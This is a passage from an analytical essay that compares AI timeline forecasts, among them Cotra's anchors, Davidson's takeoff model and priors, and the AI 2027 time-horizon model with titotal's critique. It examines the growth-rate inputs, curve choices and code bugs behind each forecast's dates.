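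Hobbhahn's best guess was a halving time of 1.3 to 1.6 years (16 to 19 months). Alexander rightly credits him with seeing that progress would be faster than Cotra assumed. But Hobbhahn's estimate in effect only undid her adjustment, and it still implied much slower progress than Epoch AI's figure.

The estimates at the bottom of the table measure catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once some developer has reached it. A timeline model needs the rate for capabilities that no developer has reached. The two rates could differ a great deal, since imitators can learn from the leader's methods and even its outputs. A modeler who used 32x anyway would project that the 12-order gap closes in late 2025. No economic transformation has followed so far, so that modeler probably has to accept either a larger gap or a slower rate at the frontier.

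Newer measurements have therefore made Cotra's 30% hard to defend, but they don't establish a replacement. The range of values left open in the table is wider than the one Cotra chose from in 2020.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra's rates were fixed in advance. In Davidson's model they depend partly on what AI can already do. The steps repeat for each simulated year:

1. Money, chips and algorithms determine the effective compute of the largest training run.
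2. A curve converts that effective compute into the share of tasks AI can perform, weighted by their economic value.
3. AI takes over that share of the work in chip design and algorithm research, adding to what human researchers do.
4. The extra research makes chips and algorithms improve faster, which raises effective compute in the next year.

In the model, investors also "wake up" to AI's potential when it can do about 6% of all economic tasks, and they then raise their spending faster.

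Davidson estimated that full automation would require 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. In his central estimate, going from 1% to 20% of tasks takes two orders of magnitude of effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes four more. If effective compute grew 2.5x a year, those last four would take ten years, but Davidson predicted about three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Feedback from automated research and rising spending thus shorten the timeline by about seven years, which is most of the roughly ten-year gap between Cotra's median and Davidson's median of 2043. Crox gives 2040 for Davidson's model, apparently because he refers to a single run with the best-guess inputs rather than the median of many runs.

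The feedback loop makes the model more realistic, since AI systems do help with AI research, but it also requires the modeler to make more choices. These include the distance between 20% and 100% automation, the shape of the curve between them, when investors recognize AI's potential, and how fast they spend afterwards. Davidson combined seven considerations to set the distance, including how animals' behavior changes with brain size. He shaped the curve so that AI gets through the early stages quickly, partly to keep the model flexible, although he expected the real curve to look different. Crox tried a smoother curve and found that it made little difference to the date.

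The returns to research are harder to pin down. Davidson's model has a simple rule for software:

yearly gain in algorithms = (yearly growth in research input)ʳ

He set r at 1.25, so that each doubling of the input gives 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Crox kept that value and raised the growth of research input to 2.4x a year, because 2.4 to the power of 1.25 is about 3, the yearly gain Epoch AI had measured. Growth of 1.73x a year with r = 2 would have matched the measurement equally well. But once AI begins to add to the research, doubling the input would multiply efficiency by 2.4 with Crox's setting and by 4 with the alternative. A modeler can't use past gains to choose between the two settings without a good measure of how fast research input grew.

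### Re-running the model with measured rates

Alexander reports that when Crox recalculated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers, the date came out as 2030. Crox changed the model's growth rates and also its estimate of the computation that full automation requires.

| Inputs to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | late 2034 |
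| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

To set the new requirement, Crox estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks with about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. He then used Davidson's curve to calculate that automating everything would take 2 × 10³² FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude less than Davidson's figure.

The 2.5% is a judgment. Crox pointed to METR tests in which AI systems matched human researchers given roughly four hours on research engineering tasks, and to Epoch AI's interviews with AI researchers. He gave a range of 1% to 10% and conceded that the share was hard to ground in data. The exact share has a fairly small effect. If it were 1%, the requirement would be about 5 × 10³² FLOP, which adds less than half a year at 12x growth. The length of the curve matters more, because the requirement rises a hundredfold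 if the distance from 1% to full automation is eight orders of magnitude instead of six.

The 2030 date is roughly the mean of the dates from three scenarios. Crox worked these out on spreadsheets, outside the interactive model, so that he could slow the growth of computation as costs rose. Full automation arrives in 2026 in the aggressive scenario, in 2027 or 2028 in the central one and in 2035 in the conservative one. The conservative scenario combines slower growth with the longer curve and the 1% estimate.

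So the measured rates alone moved the date by between five and six years, to late 2034. This correction is still large and is the better supported of the two. The rest of the shift depends on how much research Crox thought AI could do in 2024, on Davidson's curve, and on how Crox chose and averaged his scenarios.

### Single values for uncertain rates

Like Barnett, Hobbhahn thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used a single value for each growth rate. He would have preferred distributions that change over time. Algorithmic progress shows how much uncertainty the single values left out.

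If Cotra had given equal probability to her own halving time of about 32 months, the study's 16 months, and the 8 months she would have reached by adjusting the other way, the chance of TAI by 2036 would have been 42% instead of 25%, and the median would have moved from 2041 to 2037. This calculation uses her anchor weights and places each anchor at its median. Some of the change comes from including faster rates rather than from spreading probability over several rates. But Cotra wrote that readers could reasonably adjust in either direction, which is a reason to include those faster rates.

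Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* does put ranges on one part of the calculation. It projects that the largest training run of 2040 will use about 10³²·⁴ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁹·³ to 10³⁴·⁷, before any gains from algorithms. Cotra's fixed inputs give about 10³⁰·⁷, well inside that range. By 2050 the range spans seven orders of magnitude, the same as the gap between Cotra's short and long horizons.

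Hobbhahn's version had a median of 2036, against about 2052 for Cotra's. The difference can't be attributed to the growth rates alone, because he changed other inputs as well. He cut the computation needed to run a transformative system from ten times the brain's to about a third of the brain's. That change alone lowers the horizon anchors by 2.7 orders of magnitude, equivalent to about five years of 3.6x growth. He also kept single values for the growth rates, and widened his personal forecast by hand to compensate.

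Alexander recounts a more basic complaint from the blogger nostalgebraist, who argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended essentially on the one assumption that Moore's Law (the long-running improvement in computer chips) would continue. Nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that her forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers, and that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

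Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's Law but right that the model depended on one or two poorly supported inputs. The first judgment is a little harsh, because nearly all the growth in Cotra's model after the early 2040s does come from cheaper computation, as nostalgebraist said. Spending reaches its ceiling then, and the medium horizon's algorithmic gains run out at about the same time. The falling price of computation is not decisive for a forecast of the next two decades. If it had stopped falling in 2020 and the other growth had continued, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude would have taken about six more years to close.

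His aside about algorithms turned out to matter more. By Alexander's figures, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the difference between 3.6x and 10.7x, measured in orders of magnitude. Algorithms have no special role in the arithmetic, and they dominated the error because Cotra's estimate of them was furthest from what Epoch AI later measured. Her own account of the evidence was a good guide to where her estimates might be furthest off.

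### Mistaken or tuned

A later measurement can show that an input was wrong without showing why the modeler chose it. For example, Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress was much too low, and it would have suited anyone who wanted a date around 2050.

Her estimates show some signs of a bias toward slower progress. She adjusted the 16 months for three reasons, all of which implied slower progress, although she knew that other reasons might imply faster progress. Alexander also notes that her smaller errors moved the date in the same direction. An investment boom is enough to produce these errors together, so their shared direction is less suspicious than it would be if they were independent. When more money goes into AI, developers buy more chips, run them for longer and hire more people to improve algorithms, so a modeler who underestimates the boom will set several rates too low at once.

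The evidence for an ordinary mistake is stronger. Very little data on algorithmic progress existed in 2020. Cotra said which study she had used and in which direction she had adjusted its result, and she said she had worked on this part of the model least. Davidson used a similarly low rate three years later, even though his median forecast was ten years earlier than hers, so the rate doesn't seem to have been tied to one preferred date. But he was building on her model and may have inherited the rate from it. People dispute whether she would have changed another input to compensate if the study had shown faster progress, and her published reasons can't settle this.

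Crox's re-run deserves the same scrutiny. Alexander remarks that its date of 2030 "matches the current vibes", and when Crox wrote, many people in AI had come to expect very capable systems within a few years. Crox took the growth rates from Epoch AI, so he had little freedom to choose them. He had far more freedom in estimating how much research AI could already automate, and that estimate also brought the date forward.

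## Choosing a prior from the history of AI research

To set any of the inputs discussed so far, a modeler needs some view of how AI works, such as how much computation it takes to match a brain or how fast algorithms improve. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, published two years before his compute-centric model, Davidson (2021) tried to estimate timelines without such a view. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much time, labor and computing power went into the research and that it has not yet succeeded. He asked how likely this person should think success is by a given year.

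Success here means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human costs. The result is a prior, a probability to hold before looking at more specific evidence. His central estimate is 8% by the end of 2036, and other settings he finds plausible give 1% to 18%.

### The rule for repeated failure

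The model treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The standard tool for this problem is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n straight failures. After 64 failed years, from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected the rule because it would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years.

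He replaced the 50% with an adjustable first-trial probability, p. After n failures, the next trial then has a chance of 1/(1/p + n). To get the chance of at least one success in the next m trials, multiply together the chances of failing each one and subtract the product from one. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

chance of success = m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

For 2036, n is 64 and m is 16. If p is 1/300, the chance is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%. The table also shows the chance without the 64 failures.

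| First-trial probability | Median wait expected in 1956 | Chance in 16 years, no failures yet | Chance by 2036, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The history of AI research enters this calculation only through n, and it hardly changes the result when p is low. At 1/300, six decades of failure lower the chance by less than one percentage point. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance well below 5% can't be relying mainly on the field's failures. Within this framework, they must have thought from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

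The formula assumes one "virtual success", his term for a setting that controls how much failures lower the yearly chance. He chose one by comparing the effects of different values. If p is 1/100, 50 failures lower the yearly chance to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with a tenth of one, and 1/105 with ten. He thought 1/600 was too large a change and 1/105 too small. He would also accept half a virtual success, which lowers the 4.2% to 3.6%.

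### Where the first-trial probability comes from

To choose p, Davidson compared AGI with four reference classes, which are groups of past or possible achievements that resemble it in some way. The third column shows the formula's results for his values.

| Reference class | Value of p | Chance by 2036 | His view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% | Most informative |
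| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

For the class he trusts most, he lists 11 successful efforts with a median completion time of 75 years. He adjusts downward, to a 25% chance of AGI within 100 years of effort, which corresponds to 1/300, because he picked successes and because he thinks AGI would need an unusually large number of separate achievements. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he doubts that proving one has much in common with building AGI.

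He didn't use a formula to combine the four. He favored the range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and said that if he had to pick a number, it would be about 1/300, "perhaps higher". He called all the arguments fairly weak and thought someone could reasonably differ by a factor of three in either direction. That difference alone could put the chance of AGI by 2036 anywhere from 1.6% to 8.9%.

The start date matters less. At 1/300, counting failures from 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises the chance from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 0.2%, but this counts a Bronze Age year as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson instead weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the chance was about 3%.

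### Counting research or computation instead of years

A second version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done so far, because a year in which the field doubles in size should arguably count for more than a year in which it does not grow. Davidson set the first-trial probability so that the forecast would match the calendar version if AI research grew 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. He estimated from the number of published papers that it was actually growing about 11% a year, so each calendar year counts as about two and a half ordinary ones, and the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 7.9%. Some fields grow much faster than the average, however, and the chance would have been 5.1% if he had taken 8.6% as typical.

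In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. This needs an exchange rate between research and computation. Davidson's central assumption is that doubling all past research is worth about five doublings of computation. He took this from the study of image classifiers that Cotra used for algorithmic progress. The version also needs a forecast, because the number of trials before 2036 depends on how much developers will spend. With p for a calendar year held at 1/300, Davidson gets these chances of AGI by 2036:

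| Cost of the largest run by 2036 | One doubling of computation per doubling of research | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 13% | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| $100 billion | 22% | 13% | 8.1% |

The middle column follows from the same formula. At five doublings, a tenfold increase in computation counts as about 11 years of ordinary research. The largest run grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, counting from what a dollar bought in 1956, so n is about 193. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall by two more orders of magnitude by 2036. GPT-3, the largest run in 2020, cost about $4.6 million. Raising spending to $100 million adds 1.3 orders of magnitude, so m is about 36. Raising it to $100 billion adds 4.3, so m is about 69. The choice of spending forecast therefore nearly doubles the result, although the model was supposed to avoid detailed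 claims about AI development.

Davidson averaged this method with three others that use biological quantities. Two of them rely on Cotra's figure of 10⁴¹ FLOP for evolution and start counting failures only when a training run exceeds the computation a brain does in two weeks, about 10²¹ FLOP. Developers passed that point recently, so these two methods count few failures. The average is 11% with low spending and 20% with high spending, and Davidson chose 15%. His price forecast and his high spending figure also come from Cotra's draft, so agreement between this part of his model and hers is not independent confirmation.

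### The range of results

The final estimate mixes the three definitions of a trial and includes some probability that AGI is impossible. Davidson then lowers the weight of any version that gave AGI a high chance of arriving by 2020. For example, if someone starts with equal weight on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, the failures up to 2020 cut the weight on 1/10 to about 7%, and the reweighting lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%.

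| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability for a year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a 1956 start | 100% | 85% | 20% |
| Weight on years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Cost of the largest run in 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
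| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

He set the weights by intuition. In the central case, he weighted the three definitions equally because the versions based on research and computation use more information but are more speculative, and he found these considerations about equally persuasive. Some versions in the mixture give higher results on their own. For example, one biological method, which spreads probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between two weeks of a brain's computation and all of evolution's, gives 29% by 2036 with high spending.

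Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report, says the model gives a 10% chance by about 2044 and a median after 2100. Cotra's best guess was 80% by 2100, while Davidson's was 20%.

### Fewer choices, with less data behind each

Cotra needed a dozen numbers for algorithmic progress alone. A single version of Davidson's model needs four choices: the first-trial probability, the number of virtual successes, the start date and the definition of a trial. Yet the simpler model's range isn't much narrower in relative terms. Cotra's range for 2036 runs from 2% to 45% and Davidson's from 1% to 18%, so the top of each is around twenty times the bottom. Most of Davidson's spread comes from the first-trial probability, which, as Epoch AI notes, depends heavily on a subjective choice of reference classes. Nobody can measure the chance that AI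 research would have succeeded in its first year, whereas Epoch AI was later able to measure the growth rates that Cotra had guessed.

A model with one dominant input is also easy to tune. Anyone who wants a 10% chance by 2036 can solve the formula for p, which gives 1/81. But the simple structure rules out some answers. With years as trials, a 1956 start and one virtual success, no value of p gives more than 20% by 2036. Someone who wanted 50% would have to change the structure, which readers would notice.

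Davidson writes that he sometimes constrained the inputs using judgments about what probability of AGI would be reasonable. He was aiming for "reflective equilibrium", where the inputs and the result both seem acceptable. For example, he objected to a first-trial probability of 1/10 partly because the failures up to 2020 would then move someone from 20% to 67% confidence that AGI is impossible. This meets the definition of tuning where the judgment concerned the date itself. It can still be sensible, since an absurd result is a reason to doubt an input. But to the extent that he did this, the 8% reflects his prior opinion and can't be separate evidence for it.

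He doesn't seem to have aimed at a particular number, though. He chose 2036 so that readers could compare his result with a 2016 statement by Karnofsky, who ran the organization he worked for. Karnofsky had said that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. The central estimate came out somewhat below 10%.

### Objections to the method

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the guide, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, argued that the "first trial" is not clear-cut, that it has no sensible probability and that the resulting prior is "useless". Davidson's partial answer is that a reader can ignore the trials and treat the model as a direct guess about how long AGI takes, with a median of 299 years when p is 1/300. This makes the input meaningful, but it doesn't give better grounds for choosing 299 years over 99.

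Assuming the same underlying chance every year is unrealistic, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson tested a variant in which AGI requires several independent achievements. With the chance of success in the first 100 years held fixed, the estimate rose from 4.2% to 5.4% for two achievements and 6.9% for a hundred, because the variant moves probability from the early years to later ones. Assuming that several achievements were still missing in 2020 would sharply lower the estimate, but Davidson left this out because it requires a judgment about the state of AI.

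Another commenter, on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, pointed out that the same prior should apply to other ambitious technologies, such as mind reading or medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson's second reference class addresses this. If ten such projects had all begun in 1956, the formula would predict about 0.6 successes among them between 2020 and 2030 at p = 1/100, and about 0.3 at p = 1/300. Davidson expected fewer than 0.5, which favors the lower value of p, but he put little trust in the exact numbers.

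### The estimate in 2026

In the calendar version, n and m always add up to 80 for a forecast to 2036, so the chance falls in proportion to the years remaining. If 2026 ends without AGI, the 4.2% becomes 2.6%. Davidson calculated in advance that his central estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by 2025.

Computation has grown faster than his low forecast. At the 3.6x a year in Epoch AI's data, the largest run of 2026 is about 3.3 orders of magnitude bigger than GPT-3's, which is the entire increase he forecast by 2036 in his $100 million case. Those extra trials also count as failures. If the largest run costs $100 billion in 2036, as in his high case, about three orders of magnitude of growth remain, and the computation version gives roughly 6% instead of the original 13%. Continued growth of 3.6x a year would give about 10%, but if spending also kept growing at the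 2.5x a year in the same data, a single run would cost more than $10 trillion by 2036.

These lower figures don't account for AI progress since 2020, because the formula counts the years since then as failures regardless of what AI systems can now do. In 2021, Davidson thought that evidence about AI capabilities should lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, because existing systems were so far from it. AI systems can now complete some tasks that take people hours, so such evidence gives more reason to raise the estimate than it did then. Someone using the prior as Davidson intended would start from around 4% or 5% and then adjust for this progress, but the model doesn't specify by how much.

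## Choosing the curve to extrapolate

Other modelers start from the progress of AI systems, which Davidson's prior leaves out. They track a measure of what the systems can do over time and extend the curve to the level they think a milestone requires. They have to choose the shape of the curve and which years of data to fit it to, though they avoid having to guess how much computation a brain does.

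The best-known model of this kind comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The model estimates when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

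### From fifteen minutes to ten years

The model extends METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds, on average, at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. When Lifland and Jurkovic built the model, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes. They calculate the date in five steps:

1. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median is 10 years and Jurkovic's is 1.5 months, both in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.
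2. Count the doublings between 15 minutes and that horizon.
3. Estimate how long a doubling takes now (their median is 4.5 months) and whether later doublings will take as long.
4. Add four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtract 1.2 months because companies have better models internally than they release.
5. Shorten the total, because AI systems will speed up AI research along the way.

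Like Epoch AI's interactive model, this one simulates many runs. For the third step, Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. He gave another 45% to faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the remaining 10% to slower-than-exponential growth, in which each takes 10% longer. Jurkovic's probabilities, in the same order, were 50%, 40% and 10%.

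If the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes r times as long as the last, then n doublings take

T + Tr + Tr² + … + Trⁿ⁻¹ = T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With r = 0.9, this is 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ). As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so infinitely many doublings would take a total of 10T. If the first doubling starts in April 2025 and takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in January 2029.

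The table applies both curves to the two forecasters' medians, before the last two steps.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The choice of curve moves Lifland's date by three years and Jurkovic's by 16 months. It also determines how much their other disagreement matters. Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which adds more than two years on the exponential curve but less than eight months on the faster one.

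For the last step, Lifland assumed that AI makes algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders arrive. Algorithms account for half of AI progress in the model, and computing power, which AI doesn't speed up, accounts for the other half. With every input at its median, the speedup roughly halves the wait for superhuman coders, who then arrive in July 2028 on the exponential curve and December 2026 on the faster one. Lifland's published median of August 2027 lies between these dates, so it follows from the stated inputs.

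### When the starting point hardly matters

In June 2025, a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the critique point by point that month in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and replied in detail that December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

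Titotal pointed out that the faster curve reaches infinity in 45 months from any starting horizon. If the best AI system of April 2025 could only do tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, it would need about 36 more doublings to reach Lifland's requirement than the actual best system does. Those doublings would add more than 13 years on the exponential curve but eight months on the faster one.

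The AI Futures Project replied that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer initial doubling time. Its members think the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable AI systems already are. If doublings take 4.5 months at a horizon of 15 minutes, this rule implies that the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years. Zvi conceded that very low starting horizons break the model and suggested that the acceleration should begin only once AI systems can do tasks lasting minutes. He thought this made no difference to a forecast that starts at 15 minutes.

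This answers the thought experiment, but the formula still has the property that titotal found. In half of the runs with the faster curve, the first doubling takes 4.5 months or less, so the horizon becomes infinite by January 2029 even without help from AI research. Those runs give an early date regardless of the horizon a superhuman coder needs. The first doubling time and the 10% reduction in each later doubling time almost entirely determine the result.

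### Running the curves backward

A modeler can also run such a curve backward and compare it with earlier measurements. When titotal did this, the model implied that algorithmic research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made it only 3% to 30% faster. The faster curve also fit METR's older measurements badly.

The AI Futures Project traced much of this to a bug in the last step. Lifland had meant only the extra speed from AI, the part of the multiplier above 1, to grow by a constant factor as progress continued, but the code applied the factor to the whole multiplier. Halfway through the progress from a multiplier of 1.1 to one of 8.5, the code gave 3.06 where he had intended 1.87. When run backward, the code gave multipliers below 1, as if AI tools had once slowed research down. Correcting the bug made the median date about nine months later.

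The correction also reversed which curve fitted the past better. In the published code, the exponential looked passable and the faster curve poor. Afterward, the faster curve fitted well and the exponential fitted worse. The group attributes the good fit largely to luck, since nobody had tested the fit before publication.

Such a fit can settle little, as one old measurement shows. METR's 80% horizon for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is about two seconds. The next table extends three curves from a horizon of 15 minutes in April 2025 back to GPT-3's release and forward to Lifland's requirement, leaving out any speedup from AI research.

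| Curve | Horizon in mid-2020 | Ten-year horizon reached |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter, 4.5 months now | 4 seconds | 2028 |
| Exponential, 4.5 months | 0.1 seconds | 2031 |
| Exponential, 7 months | 3 seconds | 2034 |

The first and third curves fit the measurement about equally well but reach the requirement more than six years apart. Titotal made the same point by fitting two faster-than-exponential curves with three parameters each. They were almost indistinguishable over METR's 11 data points, but by 2030 one had become infinite and the other had reached a few months.

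The AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data. It also gives little weight to the oldest measurements, because METR used a different kind of task for them and a two-second horizon for GPT-3 seems too generous. Zvi argued that the faster curve describes the future, so nobody should expect it to match the past. If he is right, a good match with past data can't support the curve either, and the case for it depends on arguments about why longer tasks should become easier to master.

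### Why ten percent

Titotal's other main complaint was that the model treated two important numbers as certain: the starting horizon of 15 minutes and the 10% reduction in the time each successive doubling takes. The write-up gave no reason for choosing 10%. The table shows how other values would change the time needed to reach Lifland's requirement if the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Ten-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
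|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 months | never |
| 5% | 51 months | 90 months |
| 8% | 42 months | 56 months |
| 10% | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 28 months | 30 months |

Raising the rate from 5% to 15% brings the date forward by almost two years. In a May 2025 update, Lifland replaced the single rate with a range, which moved his median by only about a month. A range on both sides of the old value mostly widens a forecast rather than shifting its median, so the small change doesn't mean the rate is unimportant. Zvi agreed that the model should have had more uncertainty throughout, in both directions.

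The starting horizon matters less. The AI Futures Project thought using a range for it would have little effect, and the arithmetic supports this. Halving the starting horizon adds one doubling, which takes 4.5 months on the exponential curve and less than a month on the faster one.

Lifland later tried to estimate the rate from his own coding experience by comparing how hard successive doublings seemed at different task lengths. He did this without first checking what his answers implied for the formula. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last. Comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied 30%. His own estimates therefore suggest that a constant 10% is too aggressive for short tasks and too cautious for long ones.

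He found no better formula that was equally simple, so he kept the constant rate, with a median of 8%, for the group's later AI Futures Model. He rejected 30% partly because it fitted past data poorly and partly because it seemed too aggressive compared with other trends. Blinding himself to the implications helped guard against tuning, but only in the first half of the procedure. He then compared the results with other forecasts before choosing a value.

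### Reasons to expect acceleration

The main argument for the faster curve comes from METR's original paper on time horizons. An AI system that can do everything human experts can do, at the required success rate, has an infinite horizon by definition. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such a system, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

Titotal found infinite horizons implausible because a person with unlimited time could accomplish an enormous amount. The AI Futures Project answered that METR defines a task's length by how long a person takes to do it. An AI system therefore only has to succeed at tasks people can do, within a time limit that grows with the task. Its example was human coders sped up a hundredfold, who could make about 100 attempts in the time allowed. Even a 2% chance of success per attempt would give them an 87% chance overall,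 if the attempts were independent and the coders could recognize a success.

The argument is sound if such AI is possible, but it is little help in predicting the next few years. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite. The group concedes this, though it thinks an abrupt change is unlikely. The argument also works for any rate of shortening. If each doubling took 1% less time than the last, instead of 10% less, the horizon would still become infinite, but only after 37 years.

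A second argument is that longer tasks depend on different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialized knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would depend on planning, dividing up the work, and noticing and correcting mistakes, which are skills that can be applied again and again. Titotal doubted this for language models, because they learn from examples and there are many tutorials for short tasks but few for long ones. Zvi sided with the AI Futures Project because he thought a system able to sustain an effort for a year would already have solved most of what makes a ten-year effort difficult.

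Progress on easy-to-check software tasks gives some support for a faster-than-exponential curve. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that progress on these tasks, measured at 50% reliability, is already well into the faster-than-exponential stage because AI systems can keep finding and fixing their mistakes. It adds that AI systems have trouble recognizing their mistakes on many other tasks, so this progress is weak evidence about the full job of a research engineer.

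Lifland and Jurkovic had also argued that growth was accelerating because horizons doubled every 3.5 months from 2024 but every seven months over 2019 to 2025 as a whole. The AI Futures Project now agrees that this is not strong evidence that acceleration will continue. METR itself had suggested that training AI systems to act as agents might have given a one-time boost. Another argument for acceleration was that companies used to wait longer before releasing a finished model. Titotal showed that this implies slower growth, because if the older models were ready long before release, the improvements since then took longer than the release dates suggest. Zvi agreed, and the AI Futures Project withdrew the argument.

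The group now thinks it should have given the faster curve more than 45% weight. Lifland's May update starts only 25% of runs on the faster curve but lets many others switch to it at longer horizons, so about 90% eventually accelerate. Titotal objected that recent data can't justify a bend that hasn't happened yet. Lifland replied that the conceptual arguments are stronger for long tasks, and that many of the late switches come at horizons too long to affect the date. The new schedule moved his median five months later.

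Someone who rejects the arguments for faster-than-exponential growth can turn it off in the model. In *The practical value of flawed models*, one user of the code set its probability to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. According to Lifland, this change makes superhuman coders by the end of 2027 much less likely, though still more than 10% likely if the other inputs stay the same.

### The graph and the code

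Many readers knew the forecast from a graph on the *AI 2027* website. It showed METR's measurements and a curve rising steeply to March 2027, when superhuman coders arrive in the scenario. Titotal found that the model had not produced this curve. The graph's caption gave a 15% reduction in difficulty per doubling, but the model used 10%, and the graph placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

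The AI Futures Project acknowledged the errors and later found another, a bug that applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead of each doubling of the horizon. Lifland had planned to use a typical run of the model but ran out of time, so he drew a simplified curve and set it to reach the superhuman coder at roughly the right date for the scenario. This is a documented case of someone choosing a curve to match a date, but the curve illustrated a scenario whose date the group had already fixed, and the forecast didn't use it.

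The group's members had also posted new METR results on this graph as modest support for their forecast. Titotal objected that data can't support a model by matching a curve the model didn't produce. The group pointed out in reply that the drawn curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical run, so a proper comparison would have made progress look even faster relative to the forecast. That is a fair answer on the speed of progress, but the group concedes that the results provided little evidence about whether growth was accelerating.

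Lifland's median moved more than two years later. The May update took it from August 2027 to February 2029, and 13 months of that shift came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had suggested or inspired all the changes in that update. Correcting the interpolation bug then moved the median to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

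### A second model with more parts

Lifland put more weight on a second model, which depends less on the shape of the curve. It starts from the point when AI systems score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. That is roughly the score the best human experts could achieve in eight hours. The model then adds up the time needed to close several gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback.

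Lifland and Jurkovic dated the first stage by fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores. The curve passed the target score of 1.5 sometime in 2026. They couldn't tell from the data where the curve would level off, so they assumed a ceiling of about 2.0. They reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by around half a year. Titotal replied that this only tested ceilings above the target. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI systems would never reach 1.5. The AI Futures Project defended 2.0 as an informed estimate based on what METR and human test-takers had shown to be possible.

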